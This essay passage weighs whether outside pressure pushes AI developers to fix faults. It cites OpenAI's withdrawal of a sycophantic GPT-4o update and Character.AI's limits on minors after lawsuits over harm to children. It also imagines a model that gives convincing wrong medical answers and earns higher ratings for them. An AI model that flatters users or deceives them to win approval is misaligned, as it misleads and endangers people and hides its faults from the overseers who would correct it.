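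It is harder to show that outside pressure makes developers do such things. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which shows that a developer can act quickly when it wants to. But no court or regulator had ordered the withdrawal, and the company had obvious commercial reasons to fix a product that people were mocking. Character.AI, a chatbot company, is a somewhat better example. After several families sued it over harm to their children, it announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. But regulators were also questioning the company, and it changed who could use the system, not how the system was trained.

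Pressure on developers therefore looks more promising than pressure on reviewers, but it depends on somebody outside the company noticing the fault. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them. If a model learned to give wrong medical answers that convinced both patients and doctors, few people would complain, and its ratings would probably go up.
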